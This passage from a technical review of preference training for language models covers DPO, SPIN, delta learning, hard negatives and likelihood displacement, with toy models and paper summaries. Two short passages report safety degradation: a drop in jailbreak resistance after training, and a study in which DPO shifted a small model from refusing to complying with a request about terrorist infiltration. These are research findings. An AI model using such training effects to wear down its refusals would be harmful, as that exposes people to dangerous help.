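| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected responses | 35.1 |
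| 7B model before this stage | 70.3 |
| After more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven, including a gain of 7.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but lowered IFEval by 4.5 points and two other scores by about one point. The rejected responses were clearly important, but Qwen3 32B was better than the 7B model on every test, so this is not an example of learning from weak data. After DPO, the 7B model outscored Qwen3 32B on only one test, which was in programming.

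Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that imitating a stronger model hurt because its responses were weaker than those the model being trained had already seen in SFT. The training settings may also have contributed, since the comparisons of SPIN with SFT showed how much a baseline can vary between groups. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can help where one attempt at SFT failed, but weaker evidence that the model could learn nothing more from imitation.

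Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern with weaker sources. SFT on answers from s1-7B, a small reasoning model, lowered the mathematics scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron-8B. DPO with s1-7B's answers as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected raised those scores about as much as DPO on verified answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Scores on science and programming rose steadily as the chosen responses came from stronger models, with s1-3B still supplying the rejected ones. However, the chosen responses improved as the quality gap widened, so this result does not separate their effects.

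One result from Lee and colleagues fits the hypothesis poorly. They sampled answers to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B and trained the 8B model on four kinds of pair: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four raised its mathematics average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. They conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But when both answers come from one model and are equally correct, it is unclear what makes the chosen one better. If the choice was arbitrary, the first push was zero on average, and a gain of about one point may come from noise or from some general effect of the training.

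### A proof for logistic regression

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler model. Each input x is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Its true label is 1 if its dot product with a fixed vector θ* is positive, and 0 otherwise. The student and two teachers classify inputs by the same rule, but each uses its own vector in place of θ*. A classifier's error rate is the angle between its vector and θ* divided by 180°, so an angle of 36° means 80% accuracy.

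For each input, training raises the log-probability of the label from the better teacher, y_c, and lowers that of the label from the worse one, y_r. The loss has no sigmoid weight and no reference model. The step for one input is then proportional to

(y_c − y_r) x.

The student's own probabilities cancel, as the model's distribution did in the toy case, and inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. The average step is in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. This difference points partly towards θ*, because the better teacher is closer to θ*, but also contains the teachers' errors.

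Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*, and let e₀, e_c and e_r be the parts of their scaled vectors perpendicular to θ*, which represent their errors. The student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩ > 0,

where the angle brackets mean the inner product. The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The second measures how far training would reinforce errors that the student already makes. In many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so this second term is usually small. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

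But the improvement can be tiny. If all three error directions in that example are perpendicular, the best stopping point takes the student from 80% to only about 80.2%, and training forever would bring it down to 57%, below both teachers. The theorem therefore limits the amount of training, and Ettinger and colleagues also found that early stopping mattered in practice. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the same student could reach about 87%, provided its own errors remain perpendicular to theirs. This may be one reason to take both responses from a single model family.

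It is unclear whether the theorem's result carries over to language models. The theorem assumes that a perfect classifier of the same form exists, and the claim about most teacher pairs assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Teachers that are language models learn from much of the same text as the model being trained, so they probably share many of its errors. Shared errors hurt training if the better teacher has more of them and help if the worse teacher does.

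### Learning which model wrote the answer

Fixed sources create another problem. With source labels, the best-fitting reward reflects everything that distinguishes the two models, including habits unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how informative such a habit can be. If the larger model shows some feature in a fraction p_c of its responses and the smaller model in a fraction p_r, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

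½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce this bias.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and generated new pairs of responses, using one larger and one smaller model at a time. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original pairs raised its average on four tests by 4.80 points. Training it on the new pairs lowered that average by 0.14 points, on average across the model pairings, even though the trained models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on the new pairs than on the original ones. A simple classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to GSM8K problems could tell one pair of models apart fairly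 well and another pair perfectly.

These results are consistent with a model learning style instead of quality, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences to see whether performance recovered. They also drew responses from nine models without having a judge evaluate individual answers. This raised the average gain for three of the four models they trained, from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B, though the judged data still produced much larger gains.

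The contrast with Geng and colleagues' results is hard to explain. Their Qwen 2.5 pairs worked as well as the original preference data on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger model in the same family, with an average score of 55.0 against 54.8. Length may explain part of the difference. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average, while Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of Curci and colleagues' pairs. But their OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and also did poorly.

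The larger model in a pair can also be worse on a particular trait. After Tülu was trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, its average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with a Llama pair in which the larger model is more resistant.

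### What the ranking of sources adds

Building these pairs requires knowing which source is better. Within a model family, size is a good indicator. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the Qwen 2.5 pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, close to the 63.4 from labeling by size. Size is less reliable across families, so Curci and colleagues had to rank their nine models by benchmark scores. Ranking two sources takes much less work than judging thousands of individual pairs, but it still adds information about quality that the chosen responses do not contain. The weaker model's responses also provide examples of what to move away from.

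Under the delta hypothesis, preference training can therefore do more than imitate the chosen responses, and the experiments support this for at least some pairs. They do not show that a model's own samples can provide the same benefit. When the rejected responses come from the model itself instead of a third source, the average first update is again the SFT update. For the Olmo 3 model, DPO with its own fresh samples as the rejected responses would have started in the same average direction as the SFT run that lowered its score by 5.8 points.

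## What changes when the reference model and the negatives are held fixed

The identity between preference training and SFT holds only for a single step, taken while the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model. Developers rarely train that way, because they would have to generate new text before every step. In the first round of SPIN, Chen and colleagues took about 1,560 training steps on a single set of responses. Only the first step used negatives from the current model. After that, the model kept changing while the negatives and the reference model stayed fixed.

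The toy case shows what stale negatives do. The model starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for responses A, B and C, and the demonstrator is at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Negatives from the starting model act like the second outside source in delta learning, so the current model drops out of the average push on the logits, which is

demonstrator − starting model = (−0.3, 0, +0.3).

The push therefore doesn't shrink as the model approaches the demonstrator. Only the sigmoid weights can reduce it, and with β = 0.1 they fade very slowly. The toy model reaches the demonstrator's distribution after a little more than three full steps, when the average push is still (−0.26, 0, +0.26). After ten steps the model gives C 88% of the time.

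### Where training on fixed pairs ends

Write π_c for the distribution of the chosen responses and π_r for that of the rejected ones, and suppose that the two members of each pair are independent given the prompt. As with demonstrations and model samples, the probability that response a is the chosen one in a pair with b is then σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the log of the density ratio π_c/π_r. The DPO loss is the loss of a classifier that estimates this probability from the difference in implicit reward. It is smallest when the estimates are correct, which happens when the implicit reward of each response equals the log of its density ratio plus a constant. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), so solving for the model gives

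π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [ π_c(y) / π_r(y) ]^(1/β).

Pan and colleagues prove this result differently, by setting the functional derivative of the loss to zero, and point out that it does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. It does require a model flexible enough to represent the solution. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the version for two responses, where the optimal model's odds between them equal the reference model's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β.

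Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, had already derived the case where the rejected responses come from the reference model. Their method trains a model to follow a standing instruction, such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss. The rejected response is the model's ordinary answer, and the chosen one is the model's revision of that answer to follow the instruction.

In the toy case, with the starting model as both the reference and the source of the negatives, the optimum depends heavily on β:

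| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Demonstrator | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

With β = 1 the model ends exactly at the demonstrator, with a larger β it stops short, and with a smaller one it overshoots. The best classifier has a reward gap of 1.83 between C and A for any β. Because the implicit reward is β times a change in log-probability, with β = 0.1 the log-odds of C over A must rise by 18.3, which multiplies the odds by about 91 million.

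Pan and colleagues also show that the optimum minimises

KL(π‖π_c) − KL(π‖π_r) + β KL(π‖π_ref).

If the negatives come from the reference model, the last two terms combine into −(1 − β) KL(π‖π_ref). For β below one, the objective rewards the model for moving away from the reference. At β = 1 the combined term is zero, so only the distance from the demonstrator remains.

Pan and colleagues argue from the β = 1 case that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. But they give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range of β, and at those values the optimum isn't the chosen distribution. If overshoot leads the model to always answer C, it does better than the demonstrator when C is the best answer and worse when C is a popular misconception, because it then makes that mistake every time.

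Overshoot can favour a response that the demonstrator rarely gives. Suppose the starting model gives a fourth response, D, once in a thousand times and the demonstrator gives it once in a hundred. Its density ratio is 10, against 2.5 for C. With β = 0.1 the formula raises these ratios to the tenth power, and D ends up with more than 99.9% of the probability. Stephan and colleagues describe the result for β below one as a sharpened version of the chosen distribution with a penalty on responses that the rejected source often gives. In this example the penalty matters more than the sharpening.

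The formula also covers current negatives, if we put the model itself in place of π_r and solve again. The model then comes to rest at

π ∝ ( π* × π_ref^β )^(1/(1+β)),

where π* is the demonstrator. With β = 0.1 this gives about (0.22, 0.31, 0.47), the slight shortfall that also appeared in the imitation view's analysis of a fixed reference. The demonstrations, the reference and β are the same as in the last row of the table. Replacing stale negatives with fresh ones brings C's share down from over 99.9% to 47%.

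### Repeated rounds

SPIN renews both the negatives and the reference at the start of each round. If every round reached its optimum, the result would be Chen and colleagues' update formula,

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t × (π*/π_t)^(1/β).

Let d(y) be the log of the model's probability of a response divided by the demonstrator's. Taking logarithms and subtracting log π* from both sides shows that, apart from a constant that normalisation fixes, each round multiplies d by

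1 − 1/β.

With β = 1 the factor is zero, so the model matches the demonstrator after one round. With β = 5 it is 0.8, and halving the gap takes about three rounds. With β = 0.5 it is −1, so the toy model would alternate forever between (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.18, 0.77). With β = 0.1 it is −9. The first round puts nearly all the probability on C, and the second puts nearly all of it on A, which the demonstrator gives a fifth of the time.

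Chen and colleagues conclude from the same update formula that SPIN converges to the demonstrators' distribution. When each round is fully optimised, this is true only if β is above one half. Their proof that a model already matching that distribution will not change is still correct, but if β is below one half, any small error grows from round to round.

All of this assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that finds the exact minimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated rounds can go wrong in similar ways when the labels come from judges. The paper mainly studies a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and finds similar behaviour for DPO itself. If the judges' preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model can keep shifting among the three without settling. If the preferences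 are consistent and each round uses the latest model as its reference, their effect adds up over the rounds until one response has all the probability.

Chen, He and colleagues ran their equations on preference tables for four responses, which they built from human ratings. On average, larger updates produced stronger oscillation in the 118 tables with cycles and more concentration in the 4,924 with consistent preferences. They trained no language model in these experiments, so the results test the mathematics more than how training works in practice.

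Unlike the reward from judged labels, the reward from source labels shrinks to zero as the model approaches the demonstrator. Training can therefore settle there, but it can also oscillate even if no one's preferences are cyclic. Anchoring the model more firmly to a fixed reference, one of the remedies Chen, He and colleagues suggest, can backfire. Suppose each round uses fresh negatives but keeps the original model as the reference. With β = 1, the first round reaches the demonstrator. In the second round, the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, so the best-fitting reward is the same for every response and the optimum is the original model.

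### Stopping early

Real rounds stop long before the optimum. As a rough guide, suppose a round covers only a fraction s of the way there, measured in log-probabilities. The factor then becomes 1 − s/β. With β = 0.1, a round that covers a tenth of the way lands on the demonstrator, and rounds that cover less than a fifth still converge over time. Ordinary training doesn't move every log-probability by the same fraction, so these thresholds are only approximate. (The toy model passes exactly through the demonstrator because its numbers are symmetrical. In general the path misses it.)

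At the usual values of β, then, the result depends on the learning rate and the number of steps at least as much as on the loss. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho similarly suspects that DPO works because of luck, randomness and tuning, including early stopping, rather than the reasoning behind it. Cho argues partly that a model which starts at the reference has almost nothing to learn. That is true of the hinge-loss variant Cho analyses, but under the logistic loss every pair starts with a weight of one half. The suspicion about early stopping is more convincing, because at β = 0.1 the minimum of the loss is a model that few developers would want.

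SPIN was at less risk in its last round, because with a β of 5 even a fully optimised round closes only a fifth of the gap. Another choice by Chen and colleagues increased the risk. From the second round on, they added the previous round's negatives to the new ones, so half the negatives were stale from the first step. Suppose the toy model already matches the demonstrator, and the older half of the negatives come from the starting model. The negatives then have the distribution (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), and the first average push is (−0.15, 0, +0.15), which moves the model away from the demonstrator. The proof that training leaves such a model unchanged assumes that all negatives come from the latest model. Because of the older negatives, the first average step of these later rounds was also not exactly an SFT step.

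### Why a coefficient of one does not overshoot

SPACE's score, log(π/π_t), has no β. Its loss is noise-contrastive estimation with the previous model, π_t, as the noise, so it is smallest when the score equals log(π*/π_t), which happens when π equals the demonstrator, π*. One fully optimised round therefore reaches the demonstrator, even though the negatives stay fixed during that round.

The general NCE gradient shows how the push adjusts along the way. It contains the demonstrator's probability of each response minus the current model's, which is zero when the two match and changes sign if the model goes too far. With DPO at a small β, the corresponding difference is close to demonstrator minus old model, which stays the same throughout. (Wang and colleagues print the old model's probability in place of the current model's. That is correct only at the first step of a round, and at later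 steps it would contradict their own theorem that the optimum is the demonstrator.)

The coefficient of one, rather than the separate scoring, prevents overshoot, because DPO with β = 1 has the same optimum. Comparing SPACE with a run of SPIN that uses β = 1 throughout would therefore show how much of SPACE's steadier performance comes from the coefficient and how much from scoring the responses separately.

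### When each pair occurs only once

The formula for the optimum assumes that the data contain every pair of responses in both orders and in the right proportions. Real responses are long, so the same pair almost never appears twice. A typical dataset has one demonstration and one negative for each prompt, so the demonstration is chosen in 100% of the observed comparisons for that pair. The observed odds are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows.

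A model that generalises across prompts may still behave roughly as the formula predicts, because it learns what demonstrations have in common before it memorises particular ones. With longer training, though, the probability of a stale negative can keep falling toward zero. The sigmoid weight does little to prevent this when β is small.

The loss also does not require the demonstration to become likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.1 to the chosen response and zero to the rejected one. This model minimises the loss just as well as one that always gives the chosen response, and the remaining 0.9 can be spread over any responses other than the rejected one.

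In practice the chosen response often becomes less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) reproduced it using a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses became more probable at first, but later their probability fell along with that of the rejected ones, and the probability moved to the two unseen responses.

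Yan and colleagues start their explanation from the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows very large while the chosen response's gradient vanishes. This difference arises partly because the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign. In a model with a separate logit for each response, a gradient step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more probable. The chosen response can become less probable only if the responses share parameters, and Yan and colleagues also mention that chosen and rejected responses often have many tokens and patterns in common.

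Sharing can cause displacement. Suppose the toy model's logits depend on a single parameter, and raising it by one unit raises B's logit by 3 and C's by 1 but leaves A's unchanged. If we train on one pair, with C chosen and A rejected, the parameter rises, because this widens the gap between C and A and so lowers the loss. The average rise in the logits, weighted by the responses' probabilities, is 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1. For a small step, each log-probability changes in proportion to its logit's rise minus this average, which is −1.1 for A, +1.9 for B and −0.1 for C. Training therefore makes the chosen response, C, less probable and shifts probability to B, which was not in the pair.

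SFT on C would have lowered the parameter instead, and so would DPO on average if the rejected responses were fresh samples. Rejecting A, which happens half the time, pushes the parameter up by 1. Rejecting B, which happens 30% of the time, pushes it down by 2. When C is the rejected response, it is paired with itself and has no effect. The average push is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, the same as SFT's. While the identity holds, small steps can't make the demonstrations less probable on average, even though a single pair can.

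Razin and colleagues published the best-known study of displacement in 2024. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts that they asked Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, for steps by which a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, and that it refused at first. DPO training then moved probability away from refusals, and the model could end up complying. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits them with showing that probability can shift towards undesirable outputs even when responses are one token long.

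Later work supports the role of shared parameters. In an experiment with responses written by GPT-4o, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a single independent pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely affected unrelated text. It attributes displacement to training on one response also changing the likelihood of others with similar meanings.

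Displacement is still a problem in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *ACPO* (2026) trained a model that handles images and text with standard DPO, and found that the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first and then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. DPO research mostly uses judged labels, so the problem is not specific to a model's own negatives.

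Using the model's own samples as negatives may delay the decline. Yan and colleagues compared rejected responses that were likely under the starting model with ones that were unlikely. The decline was mildest when both the chosen and the rejected responses were likely at the start, because a rejected response's probability takes longer to collapse when it starts higher. But the pairs never changed, so even the rejected responses that were likely at first stopped being typical of the model's output.

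### What to measure in a real run

We can't tell from benchmark scores whether a run is close to SFT, has overshot, or suffers from displacement. The most useful measurement is probably the average log-probability of demonstrations the model has not trained on. In the toy case, it starts at −1.30 and reaches its maximum, −1.03, when the model matches the demonstrator. It is down to −1.24 at the optimum for β = 0.5 and −6.1 at the optimum for β = 0.1. Under small SFT-like steps, it should rise and level off. If it rises and then falls while the gap in implicit reward keeps growing, the run has gone past its best imitation of the demonstrator. Overfitting can also cause a late fall, so we need to compare the run with an SFT run on the same demonstrations.

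A fall in this number could reflect overshoot or displacement, and telling them apart requires sampling from the model. After overshoot, the samples vary less than the demonstrator's responses and exaggerate whatever set the demonstrator apart from the old model. After displacement, the probability may have gone to responses that resemble neither response in the training pairs. Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations lost probability in SPIN's first round, which is compatible with both overshoot and displacement.

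The implicit reward's performance as a classifier is also informative but easy to misread. When the toy model matches the demonstrator under β = 0.1, the implicit reward gives C only a 55% chance of being the demonstration in a pair with A, but the true chance is 86%. A run that stopped in the right place therefore looks badly underconfident. If these probabilities were accurate on new pairs at this β, the model would have reached the optimum, where it gives C a probability of over 99.9%.

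To check whether the old negatives still represent the model, one can sample new responses at several points in training and compare their average log-probability with that of the old negatives. A large gap means that the old negatives are no longer representative. A more direct test is to average ∇ log π over the old negatives, which should give zero, within sampling error, if they are still representative. One can also compare the average DPO gradient with the average SFT gradient on the same prompts. The two should point in the same direction at the first step, and the identity remains a good description of the run until they diverge.

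When training is repeated over several rounds, one can track the log-probabilities of a fixed set of responses. If responses whose log-probability rose in one round tend to rise again in the next, the model is still approaching its target. If they tend to fall instead, each round is probably overshooting, and a larger β or fewer steps per round should help.

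## How much the choice of rejected response matters

If preference training only imitated the chosen responses, the choice of rejected responses would hardly matter. Pan and colleagues tested this by changing one member of each pair at a time, and concluded that the chosen response matters far more than the rejected one. Other work, including research on hard negatives, suggests that choosing rejected responses well can improve a model by several points and choosing them badly can ruin it.

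### Changing one response at a time

For each prompt, Pan and colleagues collected five responses from existing datasets and Mistral models. They used a reward model to score the responses and sorted them by score into five tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows the results for UltraFeedback prompts. Reward scores closer to zero are better. The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

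| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Average reward, chosen | Average reward, rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 |

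When the chosen response was always the best one, the rejected responses varied by 5.3 reward points and the results varied by 2.9 points. When the rejected response was always the worst one, the chosen responses varied by 4.0 reward points and the results varied by 10.7 points. The chosen response therefore had about five times as much effect per reward point as the rejected response.

Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap within each pair, but that gap cannot explain most of the difference. The gap is smaller for best over high (2.3 points) than for low over worst (3.6), yet best over high scored 7.8 points higher.

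In the UltraFeedback experiments by Pan and colleagues, each step down in the quality of the rejected responses raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval. The effect is small but may be real. Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend overall, but that is true only for their smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. All four models trained with the best chosen responses also beat continued SFT on those responses in MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA. On IFEval they scored 76.0 to 77.4, against 74.1 for SFT. The rejected responses may therefore have helped, although the two methods also used different learning rates.

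A second experiment compared pairs of datasets that differed only in their rejected responses. In one pair, making the rejected responses 1.6 reward points worse raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0. In the other, making them 3.2 points worse raised it from 28.4 to 29.2. Differences this small could be noise. Two of these datasets have the same rejected responses but different chosen ones, and making the chosen responses only 0.6 points better raised the score from 28.4 to 31.6.

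Pan and colleagues explain the weak effect by noting that the optimum for fixed pairs depends on the density ratio of chosen to rejected responses. Suppose the chosen source gives two bad answers, V and W, 1% of the time each, and good answers otherwise. One rejected source gives V 60% of the time, W 10% and good answers 30%, while another swaps the figures for V and W. Training against either source makes both bad answers less likely, because their ratios are well below the good answers' 3.3. The explanation fails if a rejected source almost never gives one of the bad answers. If W appears in only 0.1% of rejected responses, its ratio is 10, and full optimisation would favour W over the good answers.

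### Hard negatives and the normalising constant

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* starts from the idea that a rejected response is a sample for estimating a normalising constant. It defines an energy-based model

p(y) = μ(y) e^(r̂(y)) / Z, where r̂(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

and μ is whatever source supplies the candidate responses. Maximum likelihood on the chosen responses needs the gradient of log Z, which is the average of ∇r̂ over samples from p. Since p gives more weight to responses with a high implicit reward, those responses should make better negatives. They are called hard negatives because the model has trouble telling them from the chosen response.

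The resulting method, MC-PO, takes several candidates for each prompt and gives candidate i the weight

w_i = e^(r̂(y_i)) / Σ e^(r̂(y_j)).

It then draws one candidate according to these weights and uses it as the rejected response in an ordinary DPO step. The weights change as the model changes. The idea of starting a short sampling run at the data comes from contrastive divergence.

The main experiments used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The top response was the chosen one, and five lower-ranked responses were the candidates. For DPO, the rejected response was a random candidate. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the candidates itself and a larger Llama model picked the best as the chosen response. The scores below are win rates, with standard deviations over three seeds in brackets:

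| Starting model and test | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 (2.51) | 35.84 (0.31) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.25 (2.12) | 63.77 (0.81) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.22 (1.01) | 66.90 (0.74) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.88 (0.79) | 76.71 (0.24) |

The gain of 2.10 on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT is smaller than the standard deviation of the DPO runs, so the Arena-Hard gain of 3.52 is better evidence. A third model, Mistral-7B-SFT, was also trained on Nectar and gained more, 5.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.7 on Arena-Hard, but the standard deviations of its DPO runs were also larger, at 6.8 and 11.9. According to the paper, MC-PO helps less when the model writes all the candidates, because they are too similar. That holds on Arena-Hard, where the gain was only 0.83, but on AlpacaEval 2 the gain was slightly larger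 than for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT.

The selection must also have been weak for much of the training. At the start, every implicit reward is zero, so each of five candidates has a 20% chance of being selected. All the experiments used β = 0.01, so a candidate whose log-probability has risen by 10 more than the others' still has only a 22% chance, and a lead of 100 raises this to 40%. Always taking the candidate with the highest weight did about as well as MC-PO when all five candidates were available, while always taking the lowest did worse and gave more variable results.

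Using several negatives at once also helped. With three per step, MC-PO's AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 37.40, while random selection reached 34.36. Pairing each chosen response with all its candidates as separate DPO examples took four times as long to train and reached 34.18.

A rejected response can be too similar to the chosen one. When the rejected response was the chosen response with two tokens switched, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 1.08. The two responses' contributions to the DPO update cancel exactly up to the first switched token and almost cancel after it. This removes most of what the model would have learned from the chosen response under SFT, and the remaining signal mainly concerns the switched tokens.

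Adding these corrupted copies to the usual candidates lowered DPO's score to 23.62 and MC-PO's to 28.98. MC-PO, which the paper calls robust, still lost almost seven points. It is also unclear why the weights would keep a corrupted copy from being selected, since anything that makes the chosen response more probable should also raise the copy's implicit reward.

### When there is no constant to estimate

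The argument from normalising constants has a revealing special case. Let β = 1 and let the candidates come from the reference model, so that μ = π_ref. Then

Z = Σ π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) = Σ π(y) = 1.

The constant Z is one whatever the model's parameters are, and maximum likelihood on the chosen responses is SFT. Estimating Z by sampling can only add error. In the toy case, once the model matches the demonstrator, a single reference sample gives an estimate of 0.4, 1 or 2.5, depending on whether it is A, B or C. Averaged over reference samples, the estimate equals the known value of one.

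With a smaller β, Z varies, but it is the constant for the auxiliary model p, not for the language model. With β = 0.1 and the toy model already at the demonstrator's (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), Z is about 0.975 and p is about (0.47, 0.31, 0.22). Exact maximum likelihood for p would still push the logits in the direction (−0.27, −0.01, +0.28), past the demonstrator. A better estimate of Z therefore makes training follow this overshooting objective more closely, which cannot by itself explain why MC-PO would give better answers, although hard negatives may help for other reasons.

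### What theory says about the best negatives

Statisticians have studied a related question for noise-contrastive estimation: which noise distribution gives the most accurate model from a fixed number of samples? People often assumed that it should equal the data distribution, because that makes the classification hardest. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, showed that this is wrong in general. For a model with one parameter θ, the best noise is

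q(y) ∝ p_data(y) × |∂ log p(y)/∂θ|,

if noise samples vastly outnumber data or the noise is already close to the data. The second factor measures how sensitive an item's probability is to the parameter. Good noise should therefore be common where the data are common and where a change in the parameter would make a difference.

Suppose the toy model has a single parameter that raises C's logit and lowers A's by the same amount. At the demonstrator's distribution, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the sensitivities of A, B and C are 1.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The best noise distribution is then about (0.37, 0.13, 0.50). It contains much less of B than the demonstrator's distribution does because B provides little information about the parameter.

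Chehab and colleagues numerically optimised the noise for equal numbers of noise and data samples. When they estimated the variance of a Gaussian centred on zero, the best noise of the same form had 3.84 times the variance of the data.

The follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023), adds that noise with the same distribution as the data is best if only the normalising constant is unknown. The best negatives for estimating that constant are therefore not necessarily the best for training the rest of the model. The paper also concedes that the gain from optimising the noise can be modest and that the best noise can be hard to sample. In the toy example, the best noise removes only a fifth of the extra error that comes from using noise samples instead of exact maximum likelihood. SFT has none of that extra error, so this theory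 can help choose negatives for a contrastive method but gives no reason to expect the method to imitate better than SFT.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, asked which rejected responses would lead DPO to a chosen target distribution π*. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true if developers have already fine-tuned it on them. Their answer is

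π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [ π_ref(y) / π*(y) ]^β.

Setting the chosen distribution to π_ref in the optimum for fixed pairs and solving for π_r gives the rejected distribution, which should exaggerate whatever the reference model does too often. Won and colleagues call the normalised ratio π*/π_ref the differential information distribution, because it describes what the reference model still has to learn.

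Let the toy model be the reference and the demonstrator the target. With β = 1, the ideal rejected distribution is about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), which is very different from the reference model's (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With β = 0.1, it is about (0.53, 0.29, 0.18), which is close to the reference. This helps with a disagreement that Won and colleagues describe between researchers who want a large contrast within each pair and those who want a fine one. A small β amplifies small differences, so training needs less contrast to reach the same target. With β = 0.1 and the high-contrast source, a fully optimised model would produce C more than 99.9% of the time.

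Using the formula requires already knowing the target, and then it would be simpler to train on samples from the target. Won and colleagues confirmed the result with synthetic distributions built to satisfy the formula, where DPO recovered the target. They did not use the formula to select rejected responses for a language model.

They also use the differential information distribution to explain why chosen responses often become less probable in DPO. They argue that if this distribution is more spread out than the reference model's, training has to spread probability more widely, so typical responses lose some. A variant of DPO designed to prevent this drop in probability did better on knowledge questions. But with one dataset it scored 24.0 on Arena-Hard, against 25.4 to 30.0 for ordinary DPO. Some of the drop in probability may therefore be useful, at least for general instruction-following.

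### Who wrote the responses, and who labelled them

Much of the conflict goes away when we compare how each study made its pairs:

| Study | Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Labels from | Effect of the rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, quality tiers | Pool of models | Same pool | Reward model | Small |
| Pan and colleagues, online DPO | Best of that pool | Model in training | Source | Little beyond SFT |
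| MC-PO on Nectar | Other models | Other models | Dataset's ranking | Two to eleven points; collapse with near-copies |
| MC-PO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Starting model | Starting model | Larger Llama model | One to three points |
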